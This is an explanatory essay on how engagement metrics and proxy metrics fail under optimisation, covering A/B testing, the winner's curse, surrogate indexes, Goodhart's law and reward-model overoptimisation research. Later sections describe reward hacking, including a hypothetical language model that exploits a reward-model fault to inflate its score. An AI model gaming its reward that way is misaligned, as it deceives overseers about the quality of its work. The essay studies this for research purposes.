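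Captive users have much less power. In the US government's antitrust case against Google, the court cited an internal Google study which found that the company could make its search results worse without losing revenue. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google* reports that Google also admitted changing its product without worrying that users might leave, which the court took as a sign of monopoly power. On a social network, people may stay only because their friends are there.

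The customer argument applies least well to children, because a parent or an advertiser pays for what the child watches. The parent knows the price but sees little of the viewing, and a child is poorly placed to judge whether a service is worth the time it takes.

### What the user wants

Even a company devoted to its users would have to decide what those users want. Sanders noted that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. If Netflix recommended the documentaries and more people cancelled, it would be unclear whether those people truly preferred not to subscribe at all.

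Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to the host of a party whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

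In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and sees items one after another. The impulsive side reacts first. With probability $p$, an item appeals to it and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness. The reflective side gets an average value $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability $q$ that it still wants more. With each item, the user gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

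An average session therefore has two parts. The user first sees $1/(1-q)$ items that they want, and gains $v-W$ from each. The impulsive side then keeps them there for another $p/(1-p)$ items, which bring no value and cost $W$ each:

$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{welfare} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective side can foresee this, so a user whose expected welfare is negative stays away from the platform. Suppose $v=3$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish.

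| Moreishness $p$ | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As $p$ rises from 0 to 0.9, engagement nearly triples and welfare falls by 90%. Every increase would pass an A/B test that measured session length. Just above $p=0.909$ the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero welfare.

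Session length alone isn't enough to detect the problem, because better content also lengthens sessions. If $p=0$ and $q$ is about 0.93, the user again sees 14 items but wants all of them, and welfare is 28 instead of 1. Removing every temptation isn't always best. If more tempting items are also more enjoyable, so that $v=3+p$, welfare rises from 10 at $p=0$ to about 11.5 at $p=0.55$, then falls to zero at about $p=0.94$, where sessions last nearly 20 items.

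The platform in this model aims to make its users happy. Its only error is to treat what people do as what they want, so a feed that looks exploitative can result from a wrong metric alone. A company that earned a fixed sum per item and measured its profit perfectly would deliberately choose a value of $p$ just below 0.909. An outsider would see the same feed in both cases. Better information about users would lead the well-meaning platform away from that value, but would help the profit-maximising company find it.

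Some evidence suggests that people use social media more than they would on reflection. In a randomised experiment by Allcott (2019), people who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections reported higher well-being. Afterwards they used Facebook less and put a lower value on it. This fits the model, but the experiment removed all of Facebook, so it can't show how much the feed's ranking contributed. Those who deactivated it also became less polarised and knew less about the news, so the effects on everyone else are harder to call good or bad.

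Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, which is contestable. A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay imagined a recommender that follows people's considered judgments and strips out all "unvirtuous fun", leaving a service that nobody enjoys. Someone who says on Sunday that they should have watched a documentary on Friday evening may be undervaluing the fun they had instead.

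### Which remedy for which gap

Better measurement helps a company that would change course if it knew more. It could check whether people report more satisfaction after longer sessions. It could also track how many people visit as well as how long they stay, since moreish content can lengthen some users' sessions while driving others away. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest watching what people do when the app proposes a break. If many leave immediately, impulse was probably keeping them there.

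Breaks are also a form of user control, which can narrow the gap between a company and its users. Suppose one item in ten is a break that has no value, tempts nobody and leaves the appetite for content unchanged. In the example with $p=0.9$, average sessions shrink from 14 items to 9.8 and welfare rises from 1 to 5.2. With $p=0.1$, the same breaks reduce welfare slightly, from 9.9 to 9.3. A company that earns money per item has a reason not to offer breaks to users in the first case. Optional controls may not achieve much, as Sanders warned that customisation often fails because no one uses it. The default setting, which the company chooses, matters more.

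Competition can narrow the same gap by giving people an alternative. In the model, a better alternative raises $W$. If $W$ doubles from 1 to 2, the longest average session the platform can impose before the user quits falls from 15 items to 7.5. This assumes that the alternative is better, but rivals for attention may be equally moreish. It also assumes that people can reach it. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* that in September 2025 a judge barred Google from exclusive agreements to distribute its search engine, but did not make it sell the Chrome browser.

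Neither competition nor user control does much to protect outsiders, and competition can hurt them if users prefer the service that does more harm to others. The remedy is mostly law, backed by social norms. Korinek and Balwit propose impact assessments like those for new highways, bans and minimum standards for the worst cases, rights to sue, and taxes on useful activities that companies do too much of. The aim is to make companies take the harm into account, which doesn't always mean eliminating it. Law can also help protect users who can't protect themselves from companies, such as children.

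Lawmakers also face a specification problem, because people disagree about what society should want. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method, short of letting one person decide, turns everyone's preferences into a consistent ranking of all options. They recommend starting with the many choices on which nearly everyone agrees, such as not discriminating against minorities. In 2022 Facebook settled a US Justice Department lawsuit over housing ads. Smith and colleagues say the targeting of these ads allowed discrimination by race and sex. People who were never shown an ad for a flat could hardly have left Facebook in protest.

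A legal penalty makes avoiding the harm part of the company's own goal. The engineers then have a specification problem again, because they have to find a metric for discrimination that their ranking model can't satisfy while still discriminating.

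## How a proxy metric fails when it is used to choose

A metric for discrimination might track it well until engineers start using the metric to choose ranking models. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control.

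Goodhart's law covers several failures with different causes and remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In its model, someone has a goal $G$ but can see only a proxy $M$, and keeps the options for which $M$ reaches some cutoff. For a product team, the options are versions of the product and the cutoff is the launch rule.

| Mechanism | When it occurs | Product example |
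|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky noise | A change launched after a fortunate test |
| Extremal | The choice reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds | Far more ads than any past test tried |
| Causal | The chooser's own action alters the relationship | Weekly notifications that lift a seven-day activity metric |
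| Adversarial | Someone with other aims responds to the metric | Clickbait written for a feed that ranks by clicks |

### The winner's curse

The regressional case has the simplest model, $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. An option can score well because $G$ is high or because $\varepsilon$ is, so the options with the best scores are usually worse than they look. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this problem affects every inexact metric.

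Suppose the true effects of a team's changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and each test adds noise with a standard deviation of 1%. If both follow a bell curve, the expected true effect behind a measured lift of $m$ is

$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 1^2}\,m = 0.2\,m$$

A measured lift of 2% therefore implies an expected true lift of 0.4%. The chance that the change did harm is about 19%, even though a result two standard errors above zero usually counts as significant. In 1,000 such tests, about 40 changes would show a significant gain. Their measured lifts would average 2.4% and their true lifts a little under 0.5%, so a team that added up the measured lifts would report about five times the true gain.

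Experimenters call this the winner's curse and already correct for it. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) addresses the bias, and *MUSE* (2025) credits Lee and Shen (2018) with a corrected estimator for the total effect of many launches. Like the calculation above, the method in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) pulls each estimate towards what past data make plausible. Large replication studies would also remove the bias, but they are prohibitively expensive. The remaining arguments are about details. For instance, *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the gap between a winner's estimate and its true value from the gap between that estimate and the best option available.

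The correction more often changes what a team should expect than what it should launch. If every test is equally noisy, multiplying all the results by 0.2 leaves them in the same order, but the order can change when tests differ in size. A lift of 0.8% from a larger test with noise of 0.25% implies a true lift of 0.64%, more than the 0.4% implied by the more impressive result. The bell curve is also a simplification. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found somewhat fat tails in the estimated effects at Netflix. If true effects have fat tails too, a very large lift is more likely to be real than the calculation suggests.

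For this mechanism, alignment research gives product teams a name and little else.

Larger tests reduce measurement noise but not the gap between a proxy and the north star. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* simulates changes that have no effect on the north star. Such a change usually has some true effect on the proxy, and a larger test is more likely to detect it. With the paper's settings and a correlation of 0.8 between true effects on the two metrics, a team that used the proxy alone to decide what to launch would launch about 28% of these changes with 1,000 users in each group and about 45% with 20,000, although the test's nominal error rate is 5%.

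### Outside the tested range

Extremal failure happens in two ways. A team may have used too simple a rule, such as by fitting a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the range it has seen. Or the relationship may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure.

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Pandora, an American music streaming service, assigned almost 35 million listeners to different levels of advertising for 21 months. The lightest group heard an average of 2.7 ads an hour and the heaviest heard 5.0. Across that range, each extra ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by about 2%, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear.

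If the line continued, the total number of ads heard would keep rising until Pandora played about 26 an hour, or roughly one every two minutes. Most listeners would presumably have left long before that. Goli and colleagues do not extrapolate that far, and their line is good evidence about the ad loads they tested but almost no evidence about a load of 26.

Sigerson and colleagues explain that teams usually stop tests with very large effects early, whether the effects are good or bad. The long tests from which a company could learn how its proxy behaves therefore show mostly moderate effects. The workshop's participants also considered simple proxies less reliable for new products and radical redesigns. They gave the example of "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away.

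The warning from AI alignment is useful because it applies to apparent successes. The change a team most wants to launch, because its results are spectacular, may be the one for which the team has the least evidence that its proxy is reliable. How often a team gets such results depends partly on how hard it searches. It is sensible to test such a change for longer, although teams tend to stop early when the numbers are very good.

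### Moving the proxy without the goal

In the causal case, the proxy tracks the goal as long as nobody tries to change it. A participant at Sigerson's workshop gave the example of an app where engagement at seven days had predicted engagement at 60 days in past tests. A team might then send a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven would rise because people tap the notification, but they would have no new reason to use the app two months later.

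Statisticians know this as a problem with surrogates, short-term outcomes that stand in for long-term ones. Medical researchers, for example, have used counts of a type of white blood cell as a surrogate for deaths from AIDS. A surrogate index combines several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. For its predictions to be right, a change must affect the long-term outcome only through those measures, and the company must know how much the measures affect that outcome. Weekly notifications could violate the first condition by slowly annoying people in a way that no seven-day measure picks up.

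Companies often violate the latter condition by estimating the relationship from differences between users. Suppose half of an app's users have plenty of free time. They click ten items a day, and 80% of them are still active six months later. The other half are busy and click two items a day, and 40% of them stay. Across users, each extra daily click is associated with five percentage points more retention. The app then splits every article over two pages, and average daily clicks rise from six to twelve. Based on the correlation, retention should rise from 60% to 90%, but the split doesn't give users more of the free time that led them to both click more and stay.

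Sigerson and colleagues also give free time as an example of such a hidden cause, and participants from media platforms doubted that anyone could remove its influence completely. Pandora's experiment allowed Goli and colleagues to check how well standard statistical methods remove the influence of hidden causes. They used several of these methods to re-estimate the effects of advertising from ordinary differences between listeners. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. According to them, more ads would reduce paid, ad-free subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads increased them.

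A biased index can still lead to good decisions. Two organisations at the workshop reported that their indexes, built from user data, would mostly have led to the same launch decisions as long-term outcomes. But few companies have enough long-running tests to be confident of spotting the exceptions.

### Users who learn to ignore ads

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate causal failure with windmills. A builder chooses a windy site, but enough windmills can slow the wind there. Similarly, Google's search ads reduced the clicks they were meant to attract.

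A short test tends to show that more ads bring more revenue, because users' willingness to click has hardly changed yet. Suppose a site shows 10% more ads and its users eventually become 12% less willing to click. Revenue rises by 10% on the first day but ends up about 3% below where it started, since $1.10 \times 0.88 = 0.968$. If half of the decline in willingness to click happens in the first two months, revenue is still up by about 8% at the end of a two-week test.

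Running the test for longer is not enough to measure the learning. It is much smaller than the direct effect of the ads, which itself shifts with the seasons and with other changes to the site. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two designs that separate them:

- After months of different treatment, both groups get identical ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what their users learned. The drawback is that the result arrives only at the end.
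- While the long test is running, Google also shows the new ads to a fresh random set of browsers each day, taken from a large pool that has seen the old ads almost all along. On that day, these browsers and the long-term group get the same ads, so a difference between them again shows learning. The team can follow it as it develops.

In ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually to a new level. The path was close to

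$$u(t) = u_\infty\,(1 - e^{-\lambda t})$$

where $u(t)$ is the change in willingness after time $t$, $u_\infty$ is the level at which it settles, and $\lambda$ is a learning rate that was about the same for all ten changes. Models based on ad quality could predict the result of a fairly wide range of changes, though redesigns of the page were much harder to understand. Google then built these predictions into the metric by which it judged short tests.

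Other services have had different results. At Pandora, a short test would have found the right direction for the effect of extra ads on listening but underestimated its size. The estimated effect tripled between the first month and the end of the experiment, growing for about a year before mostly levelling off. Stanford GSB's *What people really think about search engine ads* describes an experiment on another search engine that moved 17% of the top ads to the side of the page. The change made users visit the search engine less, presumably because they had found some of the ads useful.

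Participants at Sigerson's workshop could say where to expect these rare reversals, which helps a company decide which tests to run longer. One example is changes to content quality. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

### People who respond to the metric

Adversarial failure needs a second party with its own goal. A publisher that earns money from visits wants clicks, whether or not readers are pleased with what they find. If a feed ranks by clicks, the publisher will write headlines that get them, and clicks will become a worse guide to what readers value.

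Facebook's ranking includes terms that push down clickbait and ad farms, which are pages that exist mainly to show advertising. Sigerson and colleagues report that the company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of these terms. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts displayed. After two years, it was less active than users with the normal feed.

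The experiment probably understates the damage of removing the terms for everyone. Publishers respond to the ranking that most people get and would hardly notice a small test group. The experiment therefore measures the effect of showing users more of the existing clickbait, but not the effect of the extra clickbait that publishers would write if the whole site removed the terms. Hohnhold and colleagues include this among the limitations of A/B tests, because an experiment that randomises users can't measure how advertisers or publishers will react.

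The alignment account is more useful here than it was for the winner's curse. It predicts that a metric can pass every test before launch and fail later, once people outside the company have had time to adapt to it. Experienced teams have learned this from dealing with spam, but a team choosing its first ranking metric may not know it.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company can check a proxy against its old experiments by comparing each change's effect on the proxy with its effect on the north star metric. Because the experiments assigned users at random, differences in how much free time users have don't bias the comparison.

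But the company usually measures both effects on the same people. If chance puts more of the enthusiastic users in the group with the new version, clicks and retention both rise in that test, and the two metrics appear to move together. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, 2024) shows that when true effects are small, this bias can be large even with many experiments. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) simulates tests in which the true effects on two metrics have a correlation of 0.2, while the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects then have a correlation of about 0.53. One remedy is to split each test's users into random halves and compare the proxy in one half with the north star in the other.

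Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect, $\hat\Delta^P$, and the true long-term effect on the north star, $\Delta^N$:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{corr}(\Delta^N, \Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1 + \Xi/\text{Var}(\Delta^P)}}$$

The numerator measures how closely the true effects on the two metrics agree. In the denominator, $\Xi$ is the variance of the test's noise and $\text{Var}(\Delta^P)$ is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments.

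The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose a retention metric has a true correlation of 0.9 with the north star, but its noise variance is 24 times the variance of its true effects. Its quality is $0.9/\sqrt{25} = 0.18$. A click metric with a correlation of 0.5 and a noise-to-effect variance ratio of 3 has a quality of $0.5/\sqrt{4} = 0.25$, so it is the better proxy. With ten times as many users, each metric's noise variance falls to a tenth, and retention becomes the better proxy, with a quality of 0.49 compared with 0.44 for clicks.

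The team applied the method to 307 real A/B tests of a large recommender system. They combined three metrics that experts had picked. They fitted the weights on three quarters of the tests and evaluated the result on the rest, repeating this with different splits until every test had been in the evaluation set.

| Metric | Share of tests with a significant effect | Proxy score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
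| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Combination by an earlier method | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The proxy score is based only on tests in which the north star moved significantly. It is the share of those tests in which the proxy moved significantly the same way, minus the share in which it moved significantly the opposite way. In an invented example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the north star moved significantly in 79 of 554 tests. The proxy moved the same way in 54 of those and the opposite way in 7, for a score of 0.59. The proxy also moved significantly in 175 tests in which the north star did not. The score leaves these out, although they make up nearly a third of all the tests and a team that relied on the proxy would launch the changes tested in about half of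 them.

The new combination is the best of the five on both score and quality, but its quality of 0.30 is modest. Under the paper's formula, which assumes that effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, such a proxy points in the right direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That figure counts every test, including many whose effects are too small to matter. Proxies get the direction right much more often when the north star metric clearly moves.

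*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* found, across 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments, that the metrics that detected effects most often were generally the ones whose effects agreed least with the long-term north star. The short-term north star had the best agreement and the worst sensitivity. The paper's method finds combinations of metrics for which neither agreement nor sensitivity can improve without a loss in the other, and people then choose among them.

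The team then followed its chosen proxy through more than 500 later experiments. The proxy detected effects 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star moved significantly, the proxy also did in 72% of cases, and the short-term north star in 40%. The proxy and the long-term north star never moved significantly in opposite directions, though the team saw this in under 1% of experiments in other analyses. Even when the long-term result was neutral, decisions based on the proxy were good for the north star on average.

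These are strong results for a fairly easy task. In the experiments used to build the proxy, "long-term" meant the last week of a 30-day test, and the north star metric was daily active users. A proxy can predict daily active users very well without measuring whether users are better off. The team also refits the proxy every five or six months and checks the launches based on it against a holdback group. These checks have found some launches that were slightly harmful.

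Netflix's figure of 95% agreement between decisions at two weeks and at two months is high partly because few versions qualified for launch. Zhang and colleagues compared 1,098 new versions across the 200 tests. Of the versions that qualified on the two-week prediction, 79% also qualified at two months, and these made up 65% of all the versions that qualified at two months. Together, the three percentages imply that only about one version in ten qualified at two months, so a rule of never launching anything would have matched the two-month decisions about 90% of the time.

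Reassuringly, the prediction would not have launched any version that turned out significantly negative. Missing a third of the winners may be acceptable too. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running 53% more tests would make up for it if the extra ideas were as good as the old ones, and two-week tests would leave room for up to four times as many. However, the proxy in this study was an early reading of the long-term metric itself. The study supports using two weeks of data in place of two months, but it did not test using clicks in place of satisfaction, or cover effects that take a year to develop, as Pandora's did.

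*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* tests a weighted mix of clicks (the proxy) and plays (the north star) on 15 Netflix tests with 50 new versions. About 60% of the versions significantly changed clicks, and about 25% significantly changed plays. With fewer than about two million users in each group, the best mix was all clicks. At the typical size of five million it was 52% clicks, and at 25 million only about 10%. The mix had higher estimated returns than either metric alone, which gives teams a practical way to address the problem of large tests passing useless changes.

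### What AI developers could borrow

Companies with many past experiments can use them to test their metrics. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) describes how ShareChat, an Indian social media company, does this with hundreds of experiments. Comparisons between two groups given the same version show how often a metric raises a false alarm. Experiments with a known winner show how often it misses a real difference or gets the direction wrong. ShareChat could get the same statistical power from a sample 3.5 times smaller by using three metrics that had never disagreed with the north star.

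According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix used 123 past tests to compare launch rules by how much each would have improved its north-star metric. Netflix adopted the winning proxy and has since computed it for 257 tests. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a reliability score for existing proxies and a way to find groups of users for whom a proxy fails.

AI developers could build something similar for part of their work. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that a chatbot company may face the same problem as a company running a feed when it adjusts its model or its model's standing instructions. The company can randomly assign users to different versions, record short-term signals such as ratings, and check who still uses the product six months later. With enough of these tests, it could learn which signals predict lasting use.

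This works because the company eventually observes the outcome, which isn't possible for many of the failures that worry alignment researchers. For example, a developer might want to know whether good behaviour in safety tests predicts good behaviour in a much more capable model that nobody is supervising. There is no past data on that outcome, and waiting for it would defeat the purpose of the test.

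The number of experiments also limits what a company can learn. Learning a surrogate index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and Sigerson and colleagues report that many platforms already have too few. A developer that trains a handful of large models has fewer still, if each model counts as one experiment. It can train many small models, but applying the results to a large one risks extremal failure. Even in ordinary product testing, an index learned from notification experiments can mislead a team that works on ranking, and old experiments go out of date.

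Google's ads team had a milder version of this shortage, since each data point took a study of about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues recommend simple models that people can interpret. They also warn against fitting a model on one change and testing it on a similar one, because the model will then look more accurate than it is. An AI developer that checks a safety measure on several versions of the same model could make the same mistake.

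## How hard a product team optimises

A flawed metric does little harm if nobody optimises hard for it. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high values of a metric, and alignment researchers have a way to quantify it.

### Measuring selection

The simplest selection process is best-of-$n$: generate $n$ options at random, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. To measure the pressure, researchers compare what comes out of the process with what would have come out without it. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

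$$D = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $Q(x)$ is how often option $x$ turns up before selection and $P(x)$ is how often it turns up afterwards. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as the process favours options that used to be rare. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Keeping only the top tenth of options makes each survivor ten times as common as before, for a divergence of $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats.

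For best-of-$n$, give each option a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting distribution that scores lower. Before selection, all ranks are equally likely. The winner's rank has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over winners:

$$D = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-10 comes to 1.4 nats rather than 2.3 because about 35% of the time none of the ten options is in the top tenth.

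| Options $n$ | Divergence (nats) | Winner's average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Then no selection process with divergence $D$ can raise the average score by more than $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations, so each further gain of the same size takes more pressure than the one before.

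### Where true reward turns down

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this pressure affects the real goal in language models. Developers often tune these models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, the experimenters replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the real goal. They used its choices on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models as proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised answers against each proxy, either by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score of the results.

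The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{D}$, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. With invented values of $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.12$, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats, which is equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The whole gain is lost at 25 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

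The decline is an average, and the pattern for a single question can be much less regular. When the question was what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score out of ten was a sponge. Out of 100, it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score below zero. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

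Gao and colleagues mostly blame the fall on extremal failure, in which the search leaves the range where the proxy was accurate. For instance, if longer answers are better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Bell-shaped noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because it makes gains smaller than they look, as in the winner's curse, but doesn't reverse them. Proxies with more parameters or trained on more data held up better. A larger language model did not reach the downturn sooner, though none of the models in these experiments was capable enough to manipulate its proxy deliberately.

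*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve seen in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Several groups, including Huang and colleagues in 2025, have reduced the damage from over-optimisation by combining reward models or by scoring answers pessimistically.

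Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much pressure a proxy can support given the data behind it. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, D\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Beyond a divergence of roughly $\log M$, more pressure brings no further gain and may do harm. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ very closely ($R^2=0.992$), but plain $\log M$ did almost as well (0.990). The larger proxies favoured the square root more clearly. In either case, true reward grows very slowly with data.

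### Counting a company's launches

An A/B test of two versions is a best-of-2 selection, if each version counts as a random draw from those the team might have built. Its divergence is only 0.19 nats, which is very little pressure. But divergences add up across independent choices, so 200 such tests come to at most about 39 nats. To get that much from a single selection, a team would have to build more than $10^{17}$ products and keep the best one. This total is also nearly four times the pressure in Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-$n$ experiment, which would suggest that any mature product is far past its peak.

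That conclusion would be wrong, partly because the calculation ignores noise, which weakens selection. With the same noise as in the winner's curse example, the better of two versions wins only about 65% of the time. The distribution of the winners' true effects then diverges from that of the candidates by about 0.03 nats per choice, or 7 nats over 200 choices.

The pressure is also spread over many small choices. Without noise, each choice improves one part of the product by 0.6 standard deviations, but the whole product ends up eight standard deviations above a random combination of the same parts. If each launch affects users separately, 200 mild choices are about as safe as one. But if every launch uses up a little of the same thing, such as users' patience with notifications, the total matters, as it did in the recommender that gave up diversity for revenue.

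Counting tests leaves out the selection people do when they design the variants. A designer who thinks of fifty headlines and tests the two most clickable has already selected hard. Kuaishou's AI agents kept 10 of their 374 ideas, which is 3.6 nats of selection for each one kept. But designers also reject ideas that would raise the metric by disgraceful means, which makes the search safer than its divergence suggests.

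Finally, the divergence depends on the starting point. Always picking the better of two finished versions gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, instead of 0.19, when the comparison is with a coin toss between them, and 200 such choices add up to 139 nats. Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different methods of optimisation. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to get the same result, and a change that has nothing to do with reward can increase it.

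They found that the two methods looked much more alike when compared by how far the proxy score had risen. This is probably the better gauge for a company too, because it can compare the rise in its metric with the range over which anyone has checked the metric against the goal. By this standard, many experiment programmes move slowly. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search raised bookings per visitor by a total of 6% in a year and a half. The average successful experiment contributed 0.3%, so only about 20 of the 250 can have succeeded.

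A ranking model searches much harder than a team running A/B tests. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidate videos for one slot takes 5.9 nats, the same as 31 noise-free A/B tests, and the model does this for every slot on every user's screen without a designer looking at the result first. The overoptimisation experiments are therefore better evidence about the ranking model than about the team.

A ranking model also has far more data. If Aouad and colleagues' rule held for product metrics, which is untested, a model trained on a billion actions could support about 15 nats more optimisation than a proxy fitted to 300 past experiments. But those actions are clicks and views, so they make the model better at predicting clicks without narrowing the gap between what people click and what they are glad they clicked. Gao and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation, because they measured how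 far a proxy drifts from its labels but not how well the labels match what people want.

### When the highest scores are mistakes

Two metrics that are equally accurate on average can lead to very different results when a team optimises hard for them, depending on how often each metric is wrong by an enormous amount. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are rare but not very rare, as with personal wealth. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the probability of more extreme values falls so fast that they hardly ever occur.

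Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a proxy $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an error independent of it. If both have light tails and $V$ has no upper limit, relaxing the limit on optimisation eventually brings as much true value as you like. If the error has much heavier tails than the value, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X+V \ge t] = E[V]$$

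When the error in scores is heavy-tailed, options with extremely high scores are no better on average than options picked at random. An option can get a huge score by being excellent or through a huge error, and the error is far more likely.

Limiting the divergence doesn't reliably prevent this. Suppose ordinary answers score within a point or two of zero, but one answer in 10,000 triggers a fault in the reward model and scores 1,000. If the language model comes to give this answer 1% of the time, it has diverged by less than 0.04 nats, but its average score has risen by about 10. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, the same divergence would raise the average by less than 0.3.

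Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using random text and a search for inputs with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about these models. But the guarantee for light tails also requires the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition. The downturn in Gao and colleagues' experiments shows that at least one of the two conditions failed there.

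The largest errors in product testing often come from broken experiments. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test at the Wikimedia Foundation in which rounding the corners of a donation box seemed to cut the result by 15%. The staff found this implausible, and the cause was a bug in how the test assigned or recorded users. Academic researchers had reported that rounded shapes raised clicks by 55% in an experiment with 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites, each with about two million users or more. They estimated increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

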